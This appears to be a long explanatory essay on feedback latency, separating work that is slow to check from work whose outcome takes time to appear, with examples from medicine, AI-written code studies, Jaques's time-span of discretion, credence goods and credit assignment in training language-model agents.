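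Tomorrow's weather depends on the state of the atmosphere now, but nobody can measure that state precisely enough to calculate the weather with certainty, because small measurement errors grow as the calculation runs forward. More instruments and computers would produce a better forecast, but the forecaster would still have to wait until tomorrow to find out whether it was right.

With the same made-up wage and experience as before, the formula of Catalini, Hui and Wu puts the cost of verifying this forecast at about $55, although the check costs next to nothing once the day has passed. Forecasts would be verifiable at any reasonable budget, which is sensible, but the $55 includes a charge for a day of waiting during which nobody has to do anything.

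### What better checkers can do

Researchers have several ways to make checking easier. A developer can write a larger test suite, so that fewer faulty programs pass. An AI critic, a model that reads another model's work and points out faults, lets a person confirm or reject specific criticisms instead of searching for problems. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the points in dispute.

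In a small example of a critic at work, Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a particular lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof did not match its Lean version, and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, it found that the Lean code used five extra derivatives where the paper used four, and it identified the relevant lines. The researchers still had to confirm this, but that is much less work than comparing the whole proof with the whole code.

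These methods can fail even when all the facts are available. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that a model checking a similar model may share its blind spots and approve its mistakes. In their formula, the cost of verification with AI becomes

c_H*(i) = min{ w · t_fb(i) / S_nm , ξ / K_C }

where ξ is the amount of computation the check requires. As K_C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and eventually every task appears affordable to verify. The authors call this false confidence and blame the correlated errors. Their remedy is to keep the checker independent of the system it checks.

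Even a checker that shares no blind spots with the investor could not know, on the day somebody makes a ten-year investment, how the company will do. It could judge the quality of the decision by examining the accounts, the market and the investor's reasoning. The second term contains no t_fb, so it wrongly implies that a cheap enough AI checker would make the investment verifiable that day.

The same applies to a debate about whether to renew a statin prescription. One model might cite a trial showing that patients of this age benefit little, which might help the doctor judging the debate make a better decision. But a longer debate would not reveal how the patient will fare.

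### Why the distinction matters if training only needs a reward

There is a good case for ignoring the distinction between slow checking and waiting for an outcome. A reinforcement learning run that needs a reward is held up for three weeks whether fact-checkers need that long to go through an essay or a forecast takes that long to resolve. Wei and Karpathy are mainly trying to predict which tasks AI will learn first, and both obstacles affect that in the same way. A firm that wants to use AI today also lacks a verdict in both cases. Nor does waiting for an outcome always take longer than checking. A forecaster waits one day for the weather, while mathematicians waited 16 years for a complete check of Hales's proof.

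This accurately describes what AI can be trained on at present, but the two obstacles need different remedies. If checking takes too much effort, a developer can hire more checkers, write better tests, train a critic or translate the work into a formal language. Progress in AI also makes these remedies easier. Hales's team took about 11 years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and OpenAI reports that formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours. Comparing two different proofs is rough, but it suggests that formal checking has become far faster. These remedies do not help when the obstacle is the wait for an outcome. A statin, for example, takes as long to prevent a heart attack as it did when Hales's team began.

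Merging the two can therefore distort a forecast about AI. Someone who labels both the diet and the essay "hard to verify", and sees that checking is getting easier, will conclude that both are about to become easy to train on. That may be true only of the essay, because the diet's effects still take time to appear. A firm makes the opposite mistake if it assumes that it can only wait to find out whether its software is secure, and it may then leave in place a flaw that a search could have found that week.

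A developer who has to wait for an outcome can spend more money on a larger trial, which makes the result less noisy, or on several trials at once, which tests more attempts in the same period. More money cannot make the period end earlier. A developer who needs a reward before then has to use something that is available sooner and predicts the outcome, and the reward will be only as good as that prediction.

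## Feedback latency: definition, measurement and the eight kinds of task

How long a developer must wait for an outcome depends on what counts as knowing it. The quality of most work becomes clear gradually. If a patient has taken a statin for two years without a heart attack, the doctor has learned something, but the next three years could still change the doctor's assessment. A measure of feedback latency therefore has to allow for partial knowledge. The definition below is this reference's own, but it uses only ordinary statistics.

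### A working definition

Let Q be the quality of a piece of work, written as a number, and let I_t be everything that anybody could observe about it up to time t after delivery. Someone who knows only what kind of work it is will be unsure of Q. The variance Var(Q), which is the average squared distance of Q from its mean, measures how unsure. Var(Q | I_t) is the variance that remains once that person takes I_t into account. Some pieces of work leave more of it than others, so the definition averages over all of them, which the symbol E denotes:

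u(t) = E[Var(Q | I_t)] / Var(Q)

This makes u(t) the share of the uncertainty left at time t. It equals 1 if nobody has learned anything and 0 if no uncertainty is left, and it never rises, because later observations add to earlier ones. The latency at tolerance a is the first t at which u(t) is at most a. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, it is the time taken to remove 90% of the uncertainty. If u(t) always stays above a, the latency is infinite.

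I_t includes anything that somebody could observe, however hard it would be to collect and analyse, so the effort of checking does not affect the latency. The starting value u(0) is the uncertainty that would remain after the most thorough inspection possible on the day of delivery, as in the thought experiment about unlimited experts.

For a proof, let Q be 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and suppose that half of all submitted proofs are valid. Then Var(Q) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The text of the proof determines whether it is valid, so no variance remains once the text exists. Therefore u(0) = 0 and the latency is zero at every tolerance, even for a proof like Hales's that takes years to check.

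For the forecast of a 70% chance of rain in Lisbon, let Q be the score, which is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If 70% is the right probability and nobody has better information, the variance of Q is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.49 − 0.09)² = 0.0336, and all of it remains at delivery. By the next morning, radar might justify a 95% chance of rain on some days with this forecast and a 5% chance on the others. In either case, the remaining variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.0076, or about 23% of the original. The latency therefore ends that morning at a tolerance of 0.25, but at 0.1 it lasts until it rains or the day ends.

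For the prescription, let Q be 1 if the patient goes five years without a major cardiovascular event and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 8% of patients on the drug have such an event and that the events fall evenly over the five years. After t years a share 1 − 0.016t of the patients have had no event, and each of them still has a chance of (0.08 − 0.016t) / (1 − 0.016t) of having one in the time left. Working out the variance gives

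u(t) = (1 − 0.2t) / (1 − 0.016t)

After one year 81% of the uncertainty remains, after two and a half years 52%, and after about four and a half years 10%. A cholesterol test a few weeks into treatment could reduce the uncertainty earlier, by an amount that depends on how well cholesterol predicts events.

Whoever applies the definition has to choose Q, and that choice affects the latency. The follow-up of the Scottish pravastatin trial suggested effects over 20 years, so a doctor whose Q includes them faces a much longer latency than one whose Q stops at five years. Latency can also be short while a rare disaster remains undetected, because the definition uses an average. Suppose 30% of a builder's houses have a fault that costs €10,000 to repair and that any inspector can see, while one house in 1,000 has a hidden weakness that will cost €50,000. The visible faults account for most of the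 variance, so u(0) is only about 0.11. At a tolerance of 0.15 the latency is zero, even though the most expensive fault is still hidden.

A researcher could estimate u(t) by taking many finished pieces of work whose final quality is known and predicting that quality from the information available at time t. The share of variance the predictions leave unexplained is an estimate of u(t). It tends to be too high, because a better predictor might have extracted more from the available information. For example, a hospital that predicted its patients' survival from a one-page form and ignored their scans would overstate the latency.

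Mistaking noticed delay for latency is a more extreme form of the same error. In the case of the Shellshock flaw, it would put Bash in the same class as a drug whose effects take 25 years to appear, even though u(0) was zero for the question of whether Bash contained the flaw.

### Decision quality and outcome quality

For a statin renewal, the latency is zero if Q is decision quality and about four and a half years if Q is the outcome in the example above. So saying that prescribing has fast or slow feedback means little unless you specify which quality you mean.

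Health researchers have worked with this distinction for decades. *The year of transparency*, a paper on cardiac care, traces it to Donabedian, who in 1966 divided indicators of quality into structure (such as staff and equipment), process (what clinicians did) and outcome (what then happened to the patients). One process indicator is whether patients left hospital after a heart attack with a prescription for a beta-blocker, a drug that eases the load on the heart.

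The delay in measuring outcomes is one reason to prefer process indicators. *Composite measures of quality of health care* calls them particularly appealing where the most relevant outcome, such as cancer recurrence, needs a long follow-up. According to *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, which describes the Japanese system, the usual outcome measure for cancer is five-year survival. A hospital's five-year survival rate published in 2026 reflects treatment given in 2021 or earlier, perhaps by different surgeons, whereas a review of whether its doctors chose appropriate drugs can cover last month.

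But a process indicator is useful only if following the process helps patients. *Hospital quality measures*, a French study, requires any indicator used to have a strong association with health outcomes. Researchers can establish that association only by following patients until the outcomes occur. A reviewer can judge today's statin renewal immediately because earlier patients took part in trials that lasted for years. For a new drug or an unusual patient, no such trials may exist, and the reviewer's verdict then predicts the outcome much less reliably.

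### Noise and delay

One patient's history is still weak evidence after the five years are over because of noise, the part of an outcome that is due to chance. Noise and delay require different remedies.

Suppose that 10% of untreated patients and 8% of treated patients have a major event within five years. A researcher wants to be 80% sure of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

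n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With only 100 patients in each group, we would expect ten events in one group and eight in the other, but the difference typically varies by chance by about four events, which is twice the effect. A single doctor with 100 patients on statins would learn almost nothing about the drug from their outcomes, however long the doctor waited.

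The definition of latency separates the two problems if Q is the drug's true effect rather than one patient's outcome. Suppose that before the trial, experts' uncertainty about this effect has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that the researchers look only at five-year results. Then u(t) stays at 1 for five years whatever the size of the trial. After that, it drops further the more patients there are, to about 0.80 with 100 per group, 0.11 with 3,200 and 0.04 with 10,000.

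A larger trial can give an early answer to a narrower question. If events come evenly, 2% of untreated and 1.6% of treated patients will have had one by the end of the first year, and about 17,300 patients per group would be enough to detect that difference. The researchers would know that the drug works in its first year but would have to predict its effect over the other four. If the drug had no effect in the first year, a trial of any size would show no benefit at that point.

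Feedback can also be very noisy when it arrives almost immediately. A shop testing whether a new page raises the share of visitors who buy something from 8% to 10% needs the same 3,200 visitors for each version, which a busy website may get in an hour.

Noise explains why health researchers often judge a single doctor by process even when outcomes appear fairly quickly. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* considers outcome measures most relevant for broad assessments, such as those of a whole region, and process measures relatively more useful for specialties or individual doctors. *The Search for an Outcome Variable That Measures Both Quality and Processes* compared an index of process quality with death rates in a cardiac surgery database from Amsterdam. The index showed differences and the death rates did not, possibly because there were too few deaths to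 distinguish a difference from chance. Deaths soon after surgery appear quickly, so waiting longer for each patient's result would have helped little, and the surgeons would have needed more patients.

### One change to a program, several delays

A single piece of work can have more than one feedback latency, because people want several things from it. When a developer changes a program, automatic tests show within seconds or minutes whether the new code gives the right outputs on the tested inputs. A colleague who reviews the change may take hours or days to decide whether the code is clear, safe and consistent with the rest of the program. It takes months or years to learn whether future developers find the code easy to change.

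Some of these waits involve no feedback latency. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 GitHub pull requests from five AI coding agents and from people. The median wait for a first human review was between one and four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Anthropic's Claude Code. Kraishan suggests that Claude Code's requests waited longer because they were larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 61 to 96 for the other agents. Each request contained everything a reviewer needed from the start, so the wait depended on how busy the reviewers were and how much they had to read.

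Maintainability has its own latency because it depends partly on what the project will need later. A program that handles prices in one currency may be well designed until the company expands abroad, and nobody reading the code can be sure whether the company will. Other aspects of maintainability are visible on the first day, such as a tangled structure that would make any change difficult. So u(0) for maintainability is between 0 and 1.

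It is uncertain how much a reader can tell about the maintainability of code on the first day. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had AI models make a second change on top of a first one written by either an agent or a person. Across four benchmarks and four models, the second change tended to succeed less well when it built on an agent's code. Standard maintainability measures computed from the code explained little of the difference. The clearest sign in the code was that the agent's version behaved slightly differently from how it should. The experiment covered only two changes in a row, while a real project goes through hundreds, and it did not test people building on agents' code.

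### How AI-written code fares after merging

Several groups have tracked AI-written code for months after it was merged, partly in response to a claim from GitClear, a company that analyses code histories. GitClear reported that the share of lines developers revert or update within two weeks was rising as AI assistants spread.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects. Developers had merged the pull requests by the end of July 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of that year, so each line had at least five months in which somebody could change or delete it. They compared AI and human code with a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which people change surviving AI lines divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that the AI code lasts longer.

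The ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when each pull request counted equally. When each line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The advantage came from agents that a developer supervises closely, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, did about as well as human code.

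The timing of the changes matters for latency, so the table shows the share of lines that somebody had changed or deleted by each of two dates.

| Author of the code | Within 14 days of merging | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |

A two-week window like GitClear's includes only about a third of the changes to AI code found in the longer window, and a little over a quarter of the changes to human code. In the first 14 days the hazard ratio for agents was 1.01, so AI and human code changed at about the same rate. A difference appeared later, which a two-week study would have missed. Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days.

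Other studies, which differed in follow-up length and in other ways, had different results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise several in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Popescu and colleagues checked code at three days, one week and three weeks, and found that people's lines survived longer than any agent's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes within 30 days and found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing one. Xia and Miller followed code for up to a year and found no significant difference in how soon developers changed agents' and people's code, but agents' code received more bug fixes.

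To see how much such choices matter, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data. The direction of the result hardly ever changed for supervised agents, but for Devin it depended on the statistical method. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, which is no more than they would get with shuffled labels.

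This is also noise, though it is easy to miss. A team that reformats 10,000 lines in one afternoon has made one decision, and counting each line as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. Fixing this would take more projects rather than a longer follow-up.

Researchers have also counted reverts, where developers undo a change. Kraishan found a revert within 90 days for 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, with the other three agents close to the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits (saved changes) 32% less often than human ones. Its revert rate for Claude Code was 1.1%, against Kraishan's 10.5%, but it counted commits and Kraishan counted pull requests. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file, which may include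 some that undid other people's work, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

Neither measure is the same as maintainability. People change good code to add features, and sometimes leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or they are afraid to change it. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, 35.6% of the commits that modified AI code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code, so most commits to either kind of code had another purpose.

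Surviving code can still contain faults. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked problems introduced by AI-written commits, including correctness and security issues, and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, some more than nine months later. The researchers could identify these problems from the code as written, so the problems persisted either because developers hadn't noticed them or because they knew and had other priorities. How long the problems persisted therefore doesn't measure how long it took for evidence of them to exist.

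The true latency in this literature is the time it takes for evidence about how agent-written code ages to appear. The code that Rahman and colleagues and Kraishan studied dates from between December 2024 and July 2025, and the results appeared in 2026, after the companies had released newer models. A firm choosing a coding agent today can test the current version in an afternoon, but the evidence about how its code ages comes from earlier versions. Five months is also short for software that may stay in use for decades. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) notes that the long-term burden has had little empirical study.

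### Jaques's time-span of discretion

The idea of measuring work by how long its faults stay hidden is much older than AI. In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British firm Glacier Metals, wanted a fair basis for pay. He argued that the burden of a job lies in discretion, the part that no instruction can specify, and that one could measure this burden in time.

Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, illustrate discretion with a foreman who sends a junior worker to buy a special wrench. The foreman can prescribe the size, the price range and even the route, and a superior can easily detect a breach of these instructions. If the foreman can't describe the tool precisely, the worker has to use judgement, and the superior discovers slightly poor judgement only when its effects accumulate. Laner and colleagues point out that slow work shows at once, while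 marginally poor work comes to light later, sometimes much later.

Jaques based his original measure on the "review point", the moment at which an accumulation of slightly substandard work would come to the manager's attention. He took a longer time before that point to mean greater responsibility. The measure resembles feedback latency, but it includes the time spent doing the work, because it starts when the manager assigns the task. It also depends on how often the manager checks the work, because it ends when the manager would notice the problem. The same job would have a shorter time-span under a manager who inspected the work weekly than under one who inspected it yearly.

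Jaques later replaced the review point with the targeted completion time, because it was often hard to say exactly when slightly poor work would surface. Jaques (1964), in *The Use of Time-Span of Discretion to Measure the Level of Work*, set out the technique as a practical handbook. Laner and colleagues describe how an analyst applies the revised method:

1. The analyst learns how the organisation works and explains the concepts to the manager.
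2. The manager lists every task assigned to the role, with its objective, its starting time and the date by which it should be finished.
3. If the worker does one task at a time in an order that the manager sets, the longest task gives the time-span. A series of tasks that the manager reviews together counts as one.
4. If the worker juggles several tasks, the analyst picks out those that are due later than all the tasks before them, and the longest of these gives the time-span.

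Suppose a workshop supervisor has to draw up a weekly rota, replace a pump within three months and train an apprentice over 18 months. Under the revised method, the supervisor's time-span is 18 months. Under the original method it could be longer, because a manager might not realise that the training was slightly inadequate until the apprentice had worked alone for a year. The revision removed feedback latency from the measure, leaving only planned task length. Saffo (2011), in *Time Span of Discretion*, describes the concept as the length of the longest task that a person can successfully undertake, from a single shift for a line worker to several years for a chief executive.

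The method has a mixed record. Time-spans rose with rank, and people in different jobs with similar time-spans named similar amounts as fair pay. But trained analysts disagreed about the time-spans of the same jobs, and agreement about fair pay was weakest among wage earners. Glacier's own workers refused to let the method replace collective bargaining or job evaluation. Laner and colleagues thought that wage earners probably also wanted pay to reflect effort, experience and qualifications.

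A manager can state a deadline without guessing how long a fault would stay hidden. This helps to explain why task length replaced feedback delay in Jaques's method, and it also favours task length in the measurement of AI. But the idea of delay survives in what Jaques wrote about judgement. Bioss' *The Day of Judgement* quotes him on people who choose a course of action without being able to say fully why: "we are not sure, and only time will tell".

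### Goods whose quality the buyer learns late

Economists have a related classification of goods, based on what buyers know and when. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe the scheme that Phillip Nelson introduced in 1970. Buyers already know the qualities of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They can learn about search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before buying. They learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, only by using them.

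Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not learn even after using them. Repairs are the typical example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) observes that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, and that a patient does just as well after an unnecessary appendix operation as after a necessary one. A bad result doesn't prove poor service either, since a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up can start to hurt.

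Search and experience goods fit the definition of latency fairly well. For a shirt, a search good, u(0) is close to zero before the sale. For a bottle of wine, an experience good, u falls to zero when somebody opens it, which may be 20 years after the sale if the buyer stores the bottle.

Credence goods are harder to classify because customers may be unable to judge them for several reasons. Often the customer lacks expertise. A second mechanic could look at the old brake shoes and say that afternoon whether they had worn out, so the latency is zero and the customer's problem is how hard it is to check. The other main example in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) is a taxi ride in a strange city. Phone maps solved that problem by making the route easier to check during the ride.

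In other cases the evidence disappears. Once the garage has thrown away the old brake shoes, nobody can examine them, and later driving will not show what condition they were in. This is the reverse of feedback latency, because the evidence was available on the first day and waiting only makes the check harder. Customers can protect themselves by asking to keep the old parts.

Sometimes nobody can ever observe the relevant fact. A patient who takes a statin and has no heart attack cannot learn whether the drug prevented one, because the same person did not also go without it. If Q is the benefit to that patient, u(t) may stay well above zero forever, in which case the latency at a strict tolerance is infinite. A trial can estimate the average benefit by comparing groups, but it does not determine the benefit to that patient.

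*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market in which customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it. Every equilibrium in the model involves fraud, even with competition. The result depends on what customers can find out, so it applies whether they lack expertise or the facts do not exist. The remedy depends on which of these is the problem. Independent inspections would help the owner of the car with the old brake shoes, but they could not show the patient whether the statin had worked.

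### The eight combinations

Task length, ease of checking and feedback latency can each be high or low, which gives eight kinds of task. The table uses rough cut-offs. A task is short if a skilled person finishes it within a working day. It is easy to check when a program, or a qualified person given an hour, can judge it from the facts available on delivery. Its feedback latency is low if u(t) falls to 0.1 within a week.

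Where quality shows slowly, the check on delivery can cover only the decision or the workmanship. An inspector can walk through an orchard and confirm that it matches its plan without knowing how much fruit it will bear. The choice of Q can also move a task from one row to another. Fixing a function so that it passes a test belongs in the first row if only passing matters, but the quality of the fix shows slowly if the owner also cares how easily people can change the code next year. Some rows contain more tasks than others, which affects any estimate of how much work AI can take over.

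| Length | Check on delivery | Quality shows | Task | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Easy | Quickly | Fixing a function that fails a test | The test passes or fails within seconds |
| Short | Easy | Slowly | Renewing a statin prescription | A physician can compare it with the guideline at once, but its effect on the patient takes years |
| Short | Hard | Quickly | Writing an essay full of factual claims | The evidence already exists, but checking each claim can take longer than writing the essay |
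| Short | Hard | Slowly | Advising a patient whether to have a slow-growing tumour removed or monitored | Specialists must weigh scans, other illnesses and the patient's wishes, and survival takes years to observe |
| Long | Easy | Quickly | Proving a theorem with a familiar statement in Lean | The kernel checks the proof, and a mathematician confirms the statement |
| Long | Easy | Slowly | Planting an orchard to a written plan | An inspector can check the varieties and spacing in an hour, but the harvest is years away |
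| Long | Hard | Quickly | Writing a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose | Referees may need years, but the text contains everything they need |
| Long | Hard | Slowly | Designing the structure of a large software system | Reviewers must understand the whole design, and later changes show how well it adapts |

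## What delayed feedback does to learning in people and machines

In four of the eight kinds of task, feedback on the quality of the work comes slowly. Psychologists have found that years of practice at such work can make people more confident without making them better at it.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided the environments where people learn from experience into kind and wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and reliable. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), on the teaching blog Learning Spy, repeats his example of a meteorologist, who understands how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and finds out the next day whether it rained. In a wicked environment, feedback is absent or biased, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience.

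In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein retell what they consider Hogarth's most compelling example. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid, and he felt the patient's tongue to confirm it. His hunches came true because he did not wash his hands and so infected his patients.

That doctor had many results within weeks, so an environment can be wicked without a long delay. An environment can also be kind despite a long delay, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse 20 years ahead and the prediction can then be clearly checked. Delay becomes misleading when people treat a lack of bad news as success. A doctor who renews a hundred statin prescriptions and hears of no problems may conclude that all the renewals were right, although the heart attacks that would count against some of them have not had time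 to happen.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost at once. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

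Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they could not explain how. Picking shares does not meet the validity condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting does not meet it either, because experts in a 15-year study did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

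Long feedback latency interferes with learning but does not lower validity. A patient's cholesterol helps predict heart attacks, but doctors know this from large studies, not from seeing what happened to their own patients.

Some of a person's tasks can meet both conditions while others do not. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. They cite a review by Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Finance professionals may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. They can carry the confidence they earned in short-term work into long-term forecasts. This is a reason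 to estimate feedback latency by task rather than by occupation.

Even clear feedback may not reduce confidence. As an army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate.

### Experiments that varied the delay

In two experiments reported in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had participants, some of them experienced managers, run a simulated service firm. The researchers studied the combined effect of the delay between choosing a strategy and seeing its full results, and uncertainty about those results.

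When several strategies could work, longer delays pushed both groups towards those with quick returns, even if a slower strategy was better. Delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategy they had believed in from the start. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the other participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected.

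*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes a similar experiment in which noise hurt learning only when delays were short. People facing long delays may have already settled on pursuing quick returns, so less noisy results would not have changed their minds.

In other experiments, people try to keep something steady, such as the stock in a warehouse. A common mistake is to keep making corrections before the earlier ones have taken effect, as when someone turns up a slow shower until it scalds. The evidence on delay is mixed, however. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, had people adjust a stock while their own actions altered the disturbances they were trying to correct. Strengthening this side effect made performance worse, but he could not show that delaying it did.

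Research since then has more often found that delay does harm. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, lists several studies in which delays made decisions worse, including Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995). To test whether people's limited reasoning was the cause, the three researchers replaced people with four simulated learners. They developed this work into a journal article in 2009.

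Each simulated manager divides 100 units of staff time among three activities, such as process improvement, maintenance and production. If the amounts are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the payoff is

a₁^(1/2) × a₂^(1/3) × a₃^(1/6)

The best split is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which gives a payoff of 36.37. The simplest learner repeats whatever has worked before. The most sophisticated one knows the form of the equation and only has to estimate the exponents. When every activity took effect immediately, all four learners averaged between 94% and almost 100% of the best possible payoff after 240 periods. Choosing a split at random and never changing it averages 74.5% of the best possible payoff.

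The researchers then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still treated every effect as immediate. As the delay grew, all four learners fell below the 74.5% that a random split earns. Many settled on a poor split and stopped experimenting.

The learners credited results to the wrong decisions. Suppose a learner moves staff time from production to process improvement, sees output fall immediately, and moves the time back. When the benefit of the improvement work arrives, the learner credits it to the way staff time is divided by then. Repenning and Sterman had seen managers make this mistake at a manufacturing company. Pressing people to work harder raised output quickly because they skipped maintenance, and the resulting breakdowns came too late to seem connected. The managers came to believe that their workers were lazy and needed constant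 supervision.

In this model, mistaken beliefs about the delay did more damage than the delay itself. In 3,000 more simulations with varied settings, each additional period of error in a learner's belief about the delay lowered its payoff by between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the type of learner. With that error accounted for, a longer delay helped one type of learner, hurt another and made no significant difference to the other two. The simulated learners could not revise their beliefs about the delay, though real managers sometimes can.

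Software can avoid attributing a result to the wrong decision more easily than people can, because it can log which decision led to each result, though delayed feedback still causes it other difficulties.

### Late reward, rare reward and credit assignment

Researchers who train AI systems use "delayed reward" loosely for any of three different problems. The reward may be late, meaning that the score isn't known until some time after the work is finished. It may be sparse, meaning that nearly all attempts fail and leave the model little to learn from. The third problem is credit assignment, which is working out which of many actions earned a single final score.

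Renewing a statin prescription has a late reward, but the reward is common, because most patients avoid a heart attack, and there is no doubt about which action to credit, because the doctor makes only one decision. Guessing the combination of a safe has a rare reward that arrives at once. A player who loses a chess game after 40 moves knows the result immediately but may not know which move lost the game, which is a credit assignment problem.

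More attempts can overcome the problems of rare reward and credit assignment. Suppose an AI agent performs a 40-step task, and one option at the third step raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%. By the formula used earlier for the statin trial, a developer who sees only the final results would need about 385 attempts with each option to detect the difference. If each attempt takes ten minutes and the developer can run a thousand at once, all the results are ready in ten minutes, whereas more computers would not make the results of a statin trial arrive sooner.

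Recent work on training language-model agents mostly concerns credit assignment and rare reward. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and, in its basic form, gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If the agent makes a mistake near the end, the method also penalises the correct actions before it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one cause of poor learning on long tasks. The other is that successful attempts are scarce, so the model learns almost nothing from most attempts.

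The training method BEACON divides each attempt at its milestones and rewards progress towards each one. On long tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents trained this way succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those trained with GRPO. The share of attempts that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0%.

Another approach uses a critic, a model that estimates the chance of eventual success at each point in an attempt. If the estimate rises from 40% to 70% after an action, the action gets a credit of 0.3. Temporal-difference learning, a classic method, is based on the same idea. *TRACE* (2026) cites it as background to its own scheme for rewarding each turn of a long task separately.

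*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that a critic, a model trained to predict final results, can keep predicting them well overall while getting worse at ranking individual actions, especially those far from the end. Its proposed method reduces the critic's influence where its predictions are unreliable, which improved results on five benchmarks.

Credit can also be assigned without a critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines coarse credit for the whole attempt with finer but noisier credit for each step. The mix for each decision depends on the probability the model assigned to its own response.

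These methods divide up a reward that somebody has to supply. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) similarly observes that earlier work mainly improves how external rewards are spread across an attempt. In this research, long-horizon tasks are tasks with many steps. A simulated household chore may take dozens of steps, but its result is available as soon as the agent stops, as with METR's original tasks.

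### What a late result costs a learner

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári worked out how much a learner loses when results arrive late. Their learner makes a long series of choices and gets each result later, labelled with the choice it belongs to. A website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor faces this delay, because new visitors arrive before it has recorded whether earlier ones clicked.

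They measure the loss as regret, which is the total reward that the best single fixed choice would have earned, minus what the learner earned. Let f(n) be an upper limit on the regret after n choices when results are immediate. If every result arrives d choices late, the limits become

- f(n) + C × d when outcomes are random draws from fixed odds, where C is a constant
- (d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1)) when an adversary picks the outcomes

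The adversary stands for making no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the limit has to hold even for the worst possible sequence, whether or not a real opponent produces it.

To see the difference, suppose that f(n) is the square root of n, that C is 1, and that results arrive 99 choices late. The limits on regret are then:

| Number of choices | Immediate results | Late results, random outcomes | Late results, adversary |
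|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 10,000 |

With random outcomes, the delay adds 99 no matter how long the learner continues, so it matters less over time. With an adversary, the delay makes the limit ten times as high in both rows.

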